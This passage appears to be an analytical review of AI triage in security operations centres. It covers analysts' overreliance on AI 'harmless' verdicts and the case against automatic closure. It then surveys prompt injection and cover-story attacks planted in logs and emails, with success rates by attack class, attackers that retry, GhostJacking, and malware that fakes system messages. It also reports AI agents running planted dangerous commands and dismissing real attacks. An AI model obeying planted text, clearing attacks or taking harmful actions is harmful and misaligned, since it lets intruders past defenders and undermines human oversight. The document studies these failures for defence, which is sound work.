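| Attack, labelled malicious | Analyst clears it | 12% | 18% |
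| Attack, labelled harmless | Analyst clears it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | Analyst calls it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | Analyst calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how hard the same kinds of email were to judge without help. Only the two rows with "harmless" verdicts show statistically significant differences. The AI's "harmless" verdicts helped analysts avoid many false alarms but also led them to miss many attacks.

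Each analyst faced only one planted miss, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about 9 of 52. The effect is very likely real, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points for the difference.

In the terms of the earlier warning-system research, the verdicts strongly affected reliance but had little effect on compliance. The cutoff formula gives scores of about 0.8 for reliance and about 0.2 for compliance. Based on the same figures, analysts do not seem to have become much worse at telling attacks from harmless emails in the "harmless" pile, since *d′* was about 1.2 with the AI and 1.3 without it. They mostly became more willing to call everything in that pile harmless.

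The scoring rule gave analysts a reason to accept the AI's "harmless" verdicts without checking. An analyst who did this for all 20 such verdicts would earn 19 points on those emails. At the error rates in the table, the Aware group averaged about 18.5 points and the Control group about 15.7. Careful review was slower and earned less than copying the AI. If the penalty for a missed attack had been more than about five times the penalty for a false alarm, instead of four times, the Aware group would have outscored an analyst who copied the AI. SOCs usually consider a missed attack worse than that, so their analysts may check more than these did. They may also check less, because a real shift lasts longer than 25 emails and analysts get no bonus for each attack they find.

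Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The Aware group spent 53% longer than the Control group on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9, which is good evidence that analysts were investigating. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up to its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) The Aware group was also not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict, but this evidence is weaker. Each analyst had only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed an increase of up to about 25 percentage points, and the Aware group accepted more than half of the false alarms.

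Bono's main figure is that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This compares the Control group, which read everything, with the Aware group's work on "malicious" verdicts alone, assuming the AI closes the rest. It also assumes that the AI makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. If 20% are malicious, and the AI finds 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, the figure falls to 3.1. Bono used the Blind group to separate the causes, and attributes 83% of the gain in both cases to skipping the "harmless" emails and 17% to analysts seeing the verdicts and explanations.

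Accuracy also rose, as measured by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of attacks found). F1 rose 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93, with an AI that makes no mistakes, and 48% with one whose precision and recall are both 80%. Most of this improvement is in precision. An analyst who sees only the emails that a perfect AI has flagged can't raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% whatever the analyst does.

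### The argument for closing "harmless" cases unseen

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it judges harmless, which is the filtering arrangement. Bono argues from the trial that this is the right design. His argument has four premises:

1. The AI finds most attacks, so few of them end up among the "harmless" verdicts.
2. Analysts still think for themselves about "malicious" verdicts, so human judgment survives where the AI raises an alarm.
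3. Analysts who see a "harmless" verdict tend to agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their review adds little protection.
4. Reviewing "harmless" verdicts takes a lot of time.

Bono concludes that analysts should not review "harmless" verdicts at all. He works for Microsoft, and his conclusion favours the way its product already works, which is a reason to check his argument closely. The paper includes enough detail to do so.

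The fourth premise is true, since the Aware group spent roughly 36 of its 50 minutes on emails labelled harmless. The second premise has the limits described above, but the argument could hold without it because that premise concerns a different set of emails.

The first premise is shakier. The AI found all 11 attacks in the sample, but a tool that finds about three quarters of attacks would still find all 11 about one time in 20. Bono himself writes that 80% recall "aligns closely" with Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. At that rate, automatic closure dismisses one attack in five even when nobody is trying to fool the AI.

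The argument fails at the third premise. Advised analysts did worse than unaided ones on the attacks the AI missed, but a SOC that stops reviewing "harmless" verdicts replaces advised analysts with no review at all, not with unaided analysts. Advised analysts still caught 54% of the missed attacks, and automatic closure would catch none. Bono's data therefore show that the AI's verdict weakens human review, but they don't show that human review is nearly worthless.

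Bono also compares the filtering arrangement with fully manual work. With an AI at 80% recall, the combined system found 70% of attacks, while the Control group found 79%. After adjusting for analysts' experience, he estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. However, in one of his research questions, he gives 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable range. His estimate is just outside that range, and the trial was too small to rule out a larger loss.

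At the rate of attacks in Microsoft's sample, 1,000 reported emails contain about 118 attacks. An AI with 80% precision and recall would label about 880 of the emails harmless, including 24 attacks. Analysts with the Aware group's speed and accuracy would need about 27 hours to review all the emails labeled harmless. They would catch 13 of the 24 attacks and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails.

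That is roughly one attack for every two hours of reading and nine false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the attack. The employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it, so much of the benefit goes to colleagues who received the same message and didn't report it. That benefit may be small for a crude mass mailing, but it could easily justify two hours' work for a convincing request to the finance department. If the AI found every attack, as it did in the 93 emails, all 27 hours would be wasted.

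Bono's results also suggest a third option, which is to keep the reviewer but hide the AI's verdict. The Control group caught 83% of the attacks that the AI had supposedly cleared. However, they also wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails. In the same example, that would mean 300 false alarms, which is too many for a whole queue, though the approach might suit a small part of it. The Blind group did something similar, judging the "harmless" pile without knowing about the AI, but the paper's comparison of accuracy by type of verdict covers only the Aware and Control groups.

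### When an attacker causes the errors

None of these figures account for attackers who try to make the AI miss an attack. Let *q* be the share of attacks that the AI wrongly labels harmless. Combined with the trial's error rates, *q* gives the share of attacks that get past both the AI and the analyst.

With advised review, analysts miss 12% of the attacks that the AI labels correctly and 46% of those it gets wrong:

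share missed = 0.12 × (1 − *q*) + 0.46 × *q* = 0.12 + 0.34*q*

With automatic closure, they still miss 12% of the attacks that the AI flags, and nobody sees the others:

share missed = 0.12 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 0.12 + 0.88*q*

Without the AI, analysts miss about 18% of attacks whatever *q* is. The exact rate is 0.18 − 0.01*q*, because the Control group missed 18% of one set of attacks and 17% of the other.

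| Share of attacks the AI gets wrong (*q*) | Missed with advised review | Missed with automatic closure | Missed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| 10% | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| 20% | 19% | 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 29% | 56% | 18% |
| 100% | 46% | 100% | 17% |

Analysts with the AI's advice miss fewer attacks than analysts without it until *q* reaches about 17%. Automatic closure loses this advantage at about 7%. An AI with 80% recall has a *q* of 20%, so by this calculation it is above both thresholds even when no attacker is trying to mislead it.

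Newer triage AIs make far fewer mistakes in tests. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that one agent missed 14 of 475 true attacks, a *q* of about 3%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a test of a triage AI called AIDA on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks. AIDA missed seven attacks, also about 3%. If analysts responded to these tools as they did to Microsoft's, they would do better under both arrangements than they would unaided.

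But an average *q* describes the attacks in the test set, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from those at random. In ten of the 225 attack investigations, at least one of AIDA's searches for records came back empty, and it dismissed four of those ten attacks. It dismissed only three of the other 215. Its *q* was therefore 40% when a search came back empty and 1.4% otherwise, although ten cases are too few to estimate the higher figure precisely. If an attacker could arrange for the records to be missing, AIDA would be much more likely to dismiss the attack than the average suggests.

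An attacker who finds one message that reliably fools the AI can send it many times. For that campaign, *q* is close to 100%, so the bottom row of the table applies. Automatic closure drops every report of the message, no matter how many employees send one in. With advised review, each report gives an analyst another chance to notice the attack. If three analysts judged three reports independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.46³, or about 10%. In practice, their judgments would not be fully independent, because each would read much the same misleading explanation, but even one catch can expose the campaign.

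The break-even points are uncertain. The 12% and 18% miss rates do not differ significantly, and if the true rates are equal, the AI provides no protection to offset its errors and both points fall to about zero. The points could also be higher. Another of Bono's tables gives the Control group's recall as 79%, a 21% miss rate, which would raise them to about 26% and 10%. Automatic closure does worse than advised review under all of these estimates, because it lets through 100% of the AI's misses instead of 46%.

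The calculation also leaves out time and false alarms. The "without AI" column assumes that people read every email as carefully as they read 25 for pay, and few SOCs can guarantee that. A team that read only half its reports would miss far more than 18%. False alarms like the Control group's would also add to the team's backlog.

The 46% might not hold in a real attack. Bono planted his errors on emails that the AI had correctly classified as malicious. An email that the AI misclassifies may also be harder for a person to judge, which would raise the miss rates for advised review and unaided work. The rate for automatic closure would not rise, because it already misses every such email. On the other hand, the Aware group had just heard that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were right, but analysts who knew that someone was attacking the tool might look more carefully.

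### Other trials of AI-assisted analysts

This trial isolates more clearly than any other of its kind what happens after an AI wrongly calls an attack harmless. Most others measure speed and accuracy when the AI is working well.

The largest of them was a randomised comparison of 148 people in security roles, run in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with the vendor Dropzone AI. The two test scenarios were unauthorised access to cloud storage and a series of failed logins. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), people who used Dropzone's tool finished investigations 45% faster in one scenario and 61% faster in the other. The association says that Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on its content.

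The accuracy figures are less clear, because both sets favour the AI but by quite different amounts. The association's announcement gives gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 97% against 86% in the first scenario and 85% against 81% in the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%.

The trial also provides little evidence about overtrust. Its scenarios were alerts that someone had already escalated, and a person had to validate a malicious finding, so it tested the kind of verdict that did no detectable harm in Microsoft's trial. Virtualization Review reports that both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and treats this as a sign that the improvement did not come from overreliance. But a person who accepts a wrong verdict can be as confident as one who reaches the right answer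 alone, so equal confidence doesn't rule out overreliance.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes a much smaller test at the university SOC where researchers built their own AI assistant. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and reported that the assistant saved them about 40% of the time on average. Using the assistant took 56% less time on the four tickets they had first done by hand, but only 4% less on the four where they used the assistant first. They alternated the order to balance out the advantage of already knowing a ticket the second time, but eight tickets are too few for a precise result. They also did not test how often they would catch the assistant's mistakes.

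Two studies of less experienced people looked more directly at bad advice. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students. Eleven worked unaided and 10 could use any large language model. The models helped with easier tasks such as judging phishing emails and ranking passwords. The right answer to one of the hard questions was to share threat intelligence, but several students with a model chose a different defence. Pekaric and colleagues conclude that fluent answers can lead people to accept wrong advice, especially if they lack the knowledge to check it.

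That pattern is worrying for triage because the cases that fool an AI are likely to be hard ones. But the study is weak evidence for the pattern, because the groups were tiny, the researchers did not deliberately introduce wrong advice, and students with a model did well on most of the other hard questions.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues tested 58 people who were not professional analysts, 34 on phishing emails and 24 on network intrusions. Each judged some cases alone and others while chatting with an AI assistant. With the assistant, people raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer attacks in the network data. They accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right, so definite wrong answers made their errors worse.

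The fall in missed intrusions may be partly due to the assistant's instructions. Tariq and colleagues told it to treat every event as potentially malicious until convincingly proven otherwise, because overly agreeable models had swayed participants in pilot tests. Such an assistant should rarely call an attack harmless, so the result doesn't show how people would perform if an attacker had manipulated the assistant into doing so. Each participant also judged only two network samples with the assistant's help.

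Microsoft told its analysts how accurate the AI was, but most analysts have to learn this from experience. Malamas and Koutras ran a simulated SOC in which the quality of an AI's advice varied over a sequence of alerts. Some participants checked less and less as they went on. Others received misleading advice early and kept overriding the AI even after its advice improved. If this is right, an attacker would benefit from waiting until analysts trust the tool. The evidence is hard to assess, though, because the paper does not give the number of participants. Everyone reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is also unclear why only some received misleading advice early.

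Explanations don't seem to be an easy remedy. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on blocking malicious web domains with 139 people who had security knowledge. Explaining the AI's decisions lowered trust in it without improving performance. Lower trust would help only if it made people better at spotting wrong verdicts.

In everyday work, analysts may avoid the problem by asking the AI for something other than a verdict. If they ask what a command does, for example, they still have to decide whether it is an attack. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed ten months of data from the security firm eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven per analyst per month. Most were for routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data or editing text.

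### Can people review every case?

Bono's argument for automatic closure is part of a wider 2026 dispute over whether people can keep reviewing AI decisions one by one. Much of that dispute is about AI agents that take actions, such as blocking an account, and only some of it applies to "harmless" verdicts.

Opponents of case-by-case review mainly argue that humans are too slow, that there will be too many agents to supervise this way, and that automation bias undermines oversight. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports that Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defence processes when the attacker is using AI agents, and said a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. An article in SC Media argues that agents will vastly outnumber the people who use them, so approval of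 every action "simply does not scale". TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) also predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* says that people defer to the machine so much that their oversight is effectively neutralised, and that a strategy which depends on someone spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log has already failed.

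Their usual alternative is "human on the loop", in which people set policies, monitor the system and handle exceptions.

Opponents could add that human review sometimes dismisses attacks the AI has found. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates analysts reviewing a growing share of alerts. As the share rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The simulation assumes that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks, so reviewing every alert discards about a tenth of the attacks the system detected. In Microsoft's trial, real people dismissed 12% of the attacks the AI had correctly flagged. By the trial's figures, acting on every AI verdict without human review would miss fewer attacks than advised review as long as *q* stayed below about 18%. But it would also mean acting on every false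 alarm, whereas the Aware group stopped 46% of them.

Supporters of human review point to the AI's mistakes and to accountability. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* cites a survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, in which 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. This shows that errors are widespread, but not how often they occur. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that agents need verifiable human authorisation. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that humans are "still necessary to make decisions, and will be", but that organisations have to think harder about where humans belong in the process.

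Many security leaders want to divide the work between AI and people. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report from the security conference of that name, reports that they advise automating high-volume, reversible tasks and keeping human approval for high-risk actions. Closing an alert is reversible in practice only if someone has a reason to reopen it. Anyone can do so with a click, but if the alert was a real attack and nobody looks at it again, the mistake will not be corrected.

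Speed is a much weaker argument against human review of "harmless" verdicts than of blocks. Waiting for a person to approve a block may delay the defence while the attacker moves, but reviewing a "harmless" verdict delays nothing because no action was planned. If the intruder is still there, even a review the next morning is better than none.

Under human-on-the-loop oversight, analysts depend on the system to flag exceptions, and it flags none when it wrongly judges an attack harmless. They would find such an attack only if their monitoring included closed cases.

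The most serious argument against full review is volume, and whether it holds depends on the queue. The SANS Institute says that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that two thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, so most organisations cannot review every alert. But reading the 880 "harmless" emails in the earlier example would take only 27 hours. Bono writes that large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of reported emails a week. At 1,000 a week, one analyst could read all the "harmless" ones and have a day or so of the working week left over.

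## How attackers influence the AI through the evidence it reads

In Microsoft's trial, Bono planted the wrong verdicts himself. A real attacker has to get the AI to produce them, usually without any access to it, and can try to do so by writing some of the evidence it reads. Web servers record the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's software sends. Login systems record the usernames people try. The sender of an email writes all of it, from the subject line to the signature. All of this text can become part of the evidence a triage AI reads.

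*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers can deliver text meant for the AI without extra effort, because the request that carries the intrusion can also carry the text. Blocking the request doesn't remove the text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack in which a log or alert preserves a blocked request word for word, and an AI agent later reads the text and acts on it.

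### Why a SOC can't delete the attacker's text

Deletion does work in a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of outages by AI agents. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, introduces AIOpsShield, a filter that removes user-written content from error logs and similar records before the agent reads them. It reliably stopped attacks through the records, and the agents did their normal work as well as before.

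The filter works there because the cause of an outage seldom depends on what a user typed. In triage, that text is often the only evidence. Nobody can tell whether a web request is an attack on the site's database without seeing its characters, or whether an email is phishing without seeing its wording and links. A filter can remove phrases that look like commands to an AI, but removing everything an attacker wrote would often remove the evidence of the attack.

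### Four aims and two methods

Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, lists what an attacker can gain by writing to the logs. There are four aims:

- **Hide an attack.** The AI judges it harmless.
- **Create a decoy.** The AI raises a case that leads analysts to investigate the wrong thing.
- **Stop the analysis.** The AI refuses, breaks off or fails before it reaches a verdict.
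- **Misuse the AI's tools.** The AI takes an action the attacker wants, such as changing a network setting.

Hiding an attack helps attackers most in the filtering arrangement, where nobody sees what the AI closes. Attackers can misuse tools only if the AI has them, so tool misuse mainly threatens the audit arrangement.

The attacker can also choose between two methods, prompt injection and a cover story. Prompt injection is text, usually an instruction, placed in data an AI reads to change what the AI does or concludes. A cover story is false but ordinary-looking content that makes an attack appear legitimate without instructing the AI. For the accounts laptop that fetched a strange file at 02:40, an attacker using prompt injection would tell the AI to close the alert, while one using a cover story would make the download look like the IT department's overnight maintenance.

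Real logs seldom contain orders addressed to an AI, so an order is a sign of attack. A cover story about maintenance is harder to spot because real logs are full of maintenance jobs. Developers often tell a triage AI to treat everything in the logs as data and never as instructions, but an AI can obey that rule and still believe a cover story, because the story gives it false information rather than orders.

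Pasquini and colleagues attacked the outage agents by planting plausible but incorrect explanations of a fault. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then chose a harmful repair. The planted text could also get past Microsoft and Meta tools that detect prompt injection.

### Which instructions work

Pandey and Bhujang published the most detailed breakdown of instructions in May 2026. They generated artificial logs and added one piece of attack text to a single field of each malicious one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then had to give a verdict, write a summary or recommend a response. The researchers compared four classes of text:

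- direct commands to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, in which the text pretends to come from the security team
- forged structure, in which the text imitates the end of the log and a finished conclusion
- commands dressed up to look like encoded data

They also compared four levels of defence. The first had no protection, and the model received only the logs. The second labelled each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter for suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the labels and warning but replaced the filter with a fixed set of answers the model could give. Attackers had the lowest average success rate against the fourth, so the table compares it with no defence. Each figure is a share of 120 malicious logs.

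| Attack text | Verdict: no defence → fixed answers | Summary: no defence → fixed answers | Response: no defence → fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Forged structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Imitation of encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Across all classes and tasks, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with fixed answers. The 11.8% average understates the risk from a selective attacker, because half the attacks it includes hardly ever work. An attacker who used only false authority and forged structure would succeed about 23% of the time against the same defence, and one who also matched the text to the task would succeed 20% to 38% of the time.

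The defence with the best average was not the best for triage verdicts. Against false authority, labels and a warning alone cut the attack success rate from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33%. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the gap is probably real. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the answers comes too late, since the model has already read the false claim. That explains why the restriction might not help, but not fully why it made attacks more successful.

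The AI was most vulnerable when writing summaries, which can mislead just by leaving something out, whereas an attack on a verdict has to change "malicious" to "harmless". With forged structure and no defence, 96% of summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. By the researchers' count, none of these summaries contained an explicit "benign" label (though the one printed example does), so software that checks only for such labels would miss nearly all of them. An analyst who reads the summary instead of the log would also struggle to spot the attack.

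These results come from one model, which was already old when it was tested. The malicious logs were textbook attacks, which the model evidently recognised easily, since it cleared none of those that carried a direct command. Attackers might need less manipulation to get subtler intrusions cleared.

### Why studies disagree about plain commands

Two months later, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Attacks that spread text over several log entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions to the model and checks on its output lowered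 the success rate to 8.4%. Karanjai and colleagues describe this as a 90.4% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 87.5%, so the 8.4% probably shouldn't be compared with the 83.4% average.

Karanjai and colleagues' average of 83.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's success rate of zero for direct commands measure different things. Karanjai and colleagues pooled attempts to conceal activity, generate false alarms, leak information and take over the model's output. Pandey and Bhujang counted only attempts to hide or play down an attack, and they reported direct commands separately from the more effective classes. Their results range from 0% to 96% with no defence, depending on the text and the task, so a different mix of texts or tasks could account for much of the gap. Different models could account for the rest.

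The age of the models also matters. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct commands would fool an undefended model 92% of the time, but the actual rate for verdicts was zero. They attribute this to safety training, because the best-known phrases are obvious targets for it.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that plain commands are weak. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested AI agents that debug cloud systems. GPT-4o resisted one blatant command in all five trials but followed a command disguised as a routine repair procedure in all five. The other study, Canale's November test of triage, is described below. For verdicts from recent models, the evidence therefore favours Pandey and Bhujang. A vendor's demonstration that a triage AI ignores crude commands is very little evidence that it resists subtler attacks.

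### An attacker who can retry

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested both methods in a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's published accounts of its own systems. The triage AI was either Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model, or the more capable Gemini 4.

Canale first added fixed, instruction-like text to the fields an attacker could write, and compared each case with an identical one without the text. When the text was in every such field of the attack's own records, flash-lite closed one case that it kept open without the text, and kept open three that it otherwise closed. Gemini 4 closed no case that it otherwise kept open. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so flash-lite's results are consistent with the text having no effect.

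In the second test, another AI model played an attacker that learns from its attempts. It wrote text for the attacker's fields, received only the triage AI's verdict, and tried again if the triage AI had not closed the case. The texts that succeeded were cover stories, such as claims that the activity was approved maintenance or a routine check. These results are for the models alone, without the safeguards Canale tested elsewhere.

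| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Cases left to attack | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four tries | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight tries | 15 (56%) | Not tested |

Including attacks they dismissed even without manipulation, flash-lite dismissed 34 of 46 attacks (74%) and Gemini 4 dismissed 8 of 28 (29%). In the phishing trial, analysts advised by the AI stopped outperforming unaided analysts once the AI got about 17% of attacks wrong, and automatic closure stopped outperforming them at about 7%. Both models would exceed those thresholds if they held for this kind of alert. The comparison is very uncertain, though, because these alerts were system logs rather than emails, and Canale chose cases in which the attacker could write something.

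Gemini 4 was clearly harder to fool, but it faced only four tries because of a spending cap, and with 24 cases the attacker's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The attacker was flash-lite, so a stronger one might do better.

In the simulation, attackers could fail and retry without consequence. In a real SOC, a failed attempt would leave an open case in front of an analyst. Failures were common, with the model calling the case malicious in 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. Canale notes that the noise from failed attempts could help defenders. An outsider also can't normally see a SOC's verdicts. For an attacker with one chance and no feedback, the first-try figures of 22% and 17% are the better guide.

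Attackers might make up for some of the missing feedback by practicing on a different model. Canale tested the texts that the attacker had written against the two Gemini models on a third, a small open model trained on the simulation's alerts. That model closed 5 of 34 cases with no added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best borrowed text for each case. Keeping the choice of triage AI secret would therefore give only partial protection.

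### When the AI can act

An attacker can do damage directly through an AI that has tools. Shah tested this in April 2026 with eight models, each of which could read cloud logs and run commands. The test system intercepted every command, so nothing ran. The share of trials in which a model tried to run the planted command exactly as written ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to investigate but not fix anything brought seven of the eight below 2%, but Llama still complied in 30% of trials.

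Spotting an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials, yet in 31 of the 160 it tried to run some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It never did so in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. We can't infer the same for Claude Opus 4.6, because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on hostile ones (16%).

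Microsoft's separate screening tool detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log.

Researchers from the security company Tenet got a very different result for Sonnet 4.6. At DEF CON they demonstrated "GhostJacking", in which poisoned logs and alerts from three widely used monitoring and security services led AI agents to make harmful changes. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. In one demonstration on another agent, the changes would have let an attacker redirect a company's web and email traffic. Tenet disguised its text as a security finding that needed fixing, and ran its agents in a different setup from Shah's. A perfect score against one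 set of attacks is evidently weak evidence that a model will resist another.

Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable setup, six of them Fortune 500 companies. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests, with no confirmed use by criminals.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

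Criminals and state-linked groups write text for security AI to read. The most elaborate example is in a piece of Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control of the machine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures. They imitate the markers an AI analysis tool uses to set off its own material, so that the AI might mistake them for messages about its own session and abort, cut short or refuse the analysis.

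Gaslight is designed to stop the analysis, and its messages are more like a cover story than a command. The earliest public example SentinelLABS identifies is a simpler Windows prototype, documented by Check Point in 2025, that relied on a single direct instruction. Check Point Research thought the prototype looked half-finished and was perhaps a test. SentinelLABS describes the purpose of Gaslight's messages but reports no trial of whether they work.

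Attackers who use prompt injection in email mostly want to hide the attack. Scholten and Filar (2026), writing for the email-security vendor Sublime Security in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the prompt injection they see in the wild is meant to get a harmless verdict from security tools. Sublime Security says elsewhere that these real attempts are far less dramatic than the demonstrations that make headlines. An early one, from September 2025, posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the email contained hidden text telling an AI to classify it as benign.

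Other phishers try to outweigh the phishing content with large amounts of harmless text instead of giving the AI instructions. IT Brew reports on emails that hide this text in type too small for a person to see. One contained an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel. IT Brew's source had counted a few dozen different cases in a week and had not seen the trick work.

These reports show that attempts are common, at least in email, but they can't show how often the attempts succeed, because vendors write about the messages they catch. If an email persuaded an AI to close a case and nobody checked the case again, the email would be missing from everyone's counts.

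### What the analyst can still see

The four aims leave different traces. An attack that stops the analysis should be the easiest to notice, because it produces an error, a refusal or an unfinished report. But it may look like an ordinary software fault, and the analyst sees it only if the system passes failed analyses to a person. Otherwise the system may judge the activity "harmless", as when the triage AI AIDA dismissed attacks after a search returned no results.

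A decoy is meant to be seen, so the analyst can check the case and find that it was false, but usually can't tell whether someone planted it deliberately. Researchers have measured decoys less than hidden attacks. Pandey and Bhujang didn't alter their harmless logs, so their figures don't measure how easily an attacker could make a harmless log look malicious.

Misused tools leave a record of the change, such as an altered network setting. But the AI made the change with its own legitimate access, and Tenet's researchers warn that security software on the machine treats such actions as authorised. Evidence of the attacker's role can also be lost. In one GhostJacking demonstration, an AI agent read a planted error report and passed the suggested repair to a second agent as its own finding. Anyone checking the second agent's work would see advice from a trusted tool.

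A hidden attack gives the analyst the least to notice. The analyst sees nothing in the filtering arrangement, and in the advisory arrangement sees only a "harmless" verdict with reasons that may be sensible. *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON poster, by Wilson, who works at Microsoft, describes altering one piece of evidence at a time for a triage agent. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent, so that the failure "reads exactly like good work". Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures before noisy escalations.

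The original text usually survives in the log or email, so an analyst who reads it can recognize an instruction written to an AI. A screenshot of the email may not be enough, because the instruction can be in type too small to see. A cover story looks normal even in the raw log, so the analyst has to check its claim against a record the attacker couldn't write, such as the IT department's own maintenance schedule.

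## Workload: rare attacks, long queues and deliberate flooding

To check a cover story against the maintenance schedule, an analyst must be alert enough to doubt the story and have enough time to look. Attackers can reduce both the analyst's alertness and the time available. Analysts stop expecting attacks when real ones are very rare, and they run out of time when there are very many alerts.

### Rare attacks are easier to miss

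People are worse at finding things that seldom turn up, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for it with email. Each participant handled 300 emails while doing simulated clerical work involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each participant's emails (3, 15 or 60). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

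On a logarithmic curve, accuracy drops by the same amount each time attacks become rarer by the same factor. Attacks become four times rarer between 20% and 5%, and five times rarer between 5% and 1%, so the two steps should reduce accuracy by similar amounts. One SOC mentioned earlier had about one true attack in 10,000 alerts. If the curve continued that far, accuracy would fall below its 1% level by about one and a half times as much as it fell between 20% and 1%. But nobody has shown that the curve continues that far, and it has to flatten somewhere because accuracy can't fall below zero.

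The experiment was also small. According to the security vendor Kaspersky, it had 33 participants, all students. If Sawyer and Hancock divided them evenly, the 1% group faced only 33 attacks in total. Layman and Roden's intrusion experiment found no significant fall in detection, but that doesn't contradict the result, because 14% of the alerts in their experiment were real attacks even in the harder condition.

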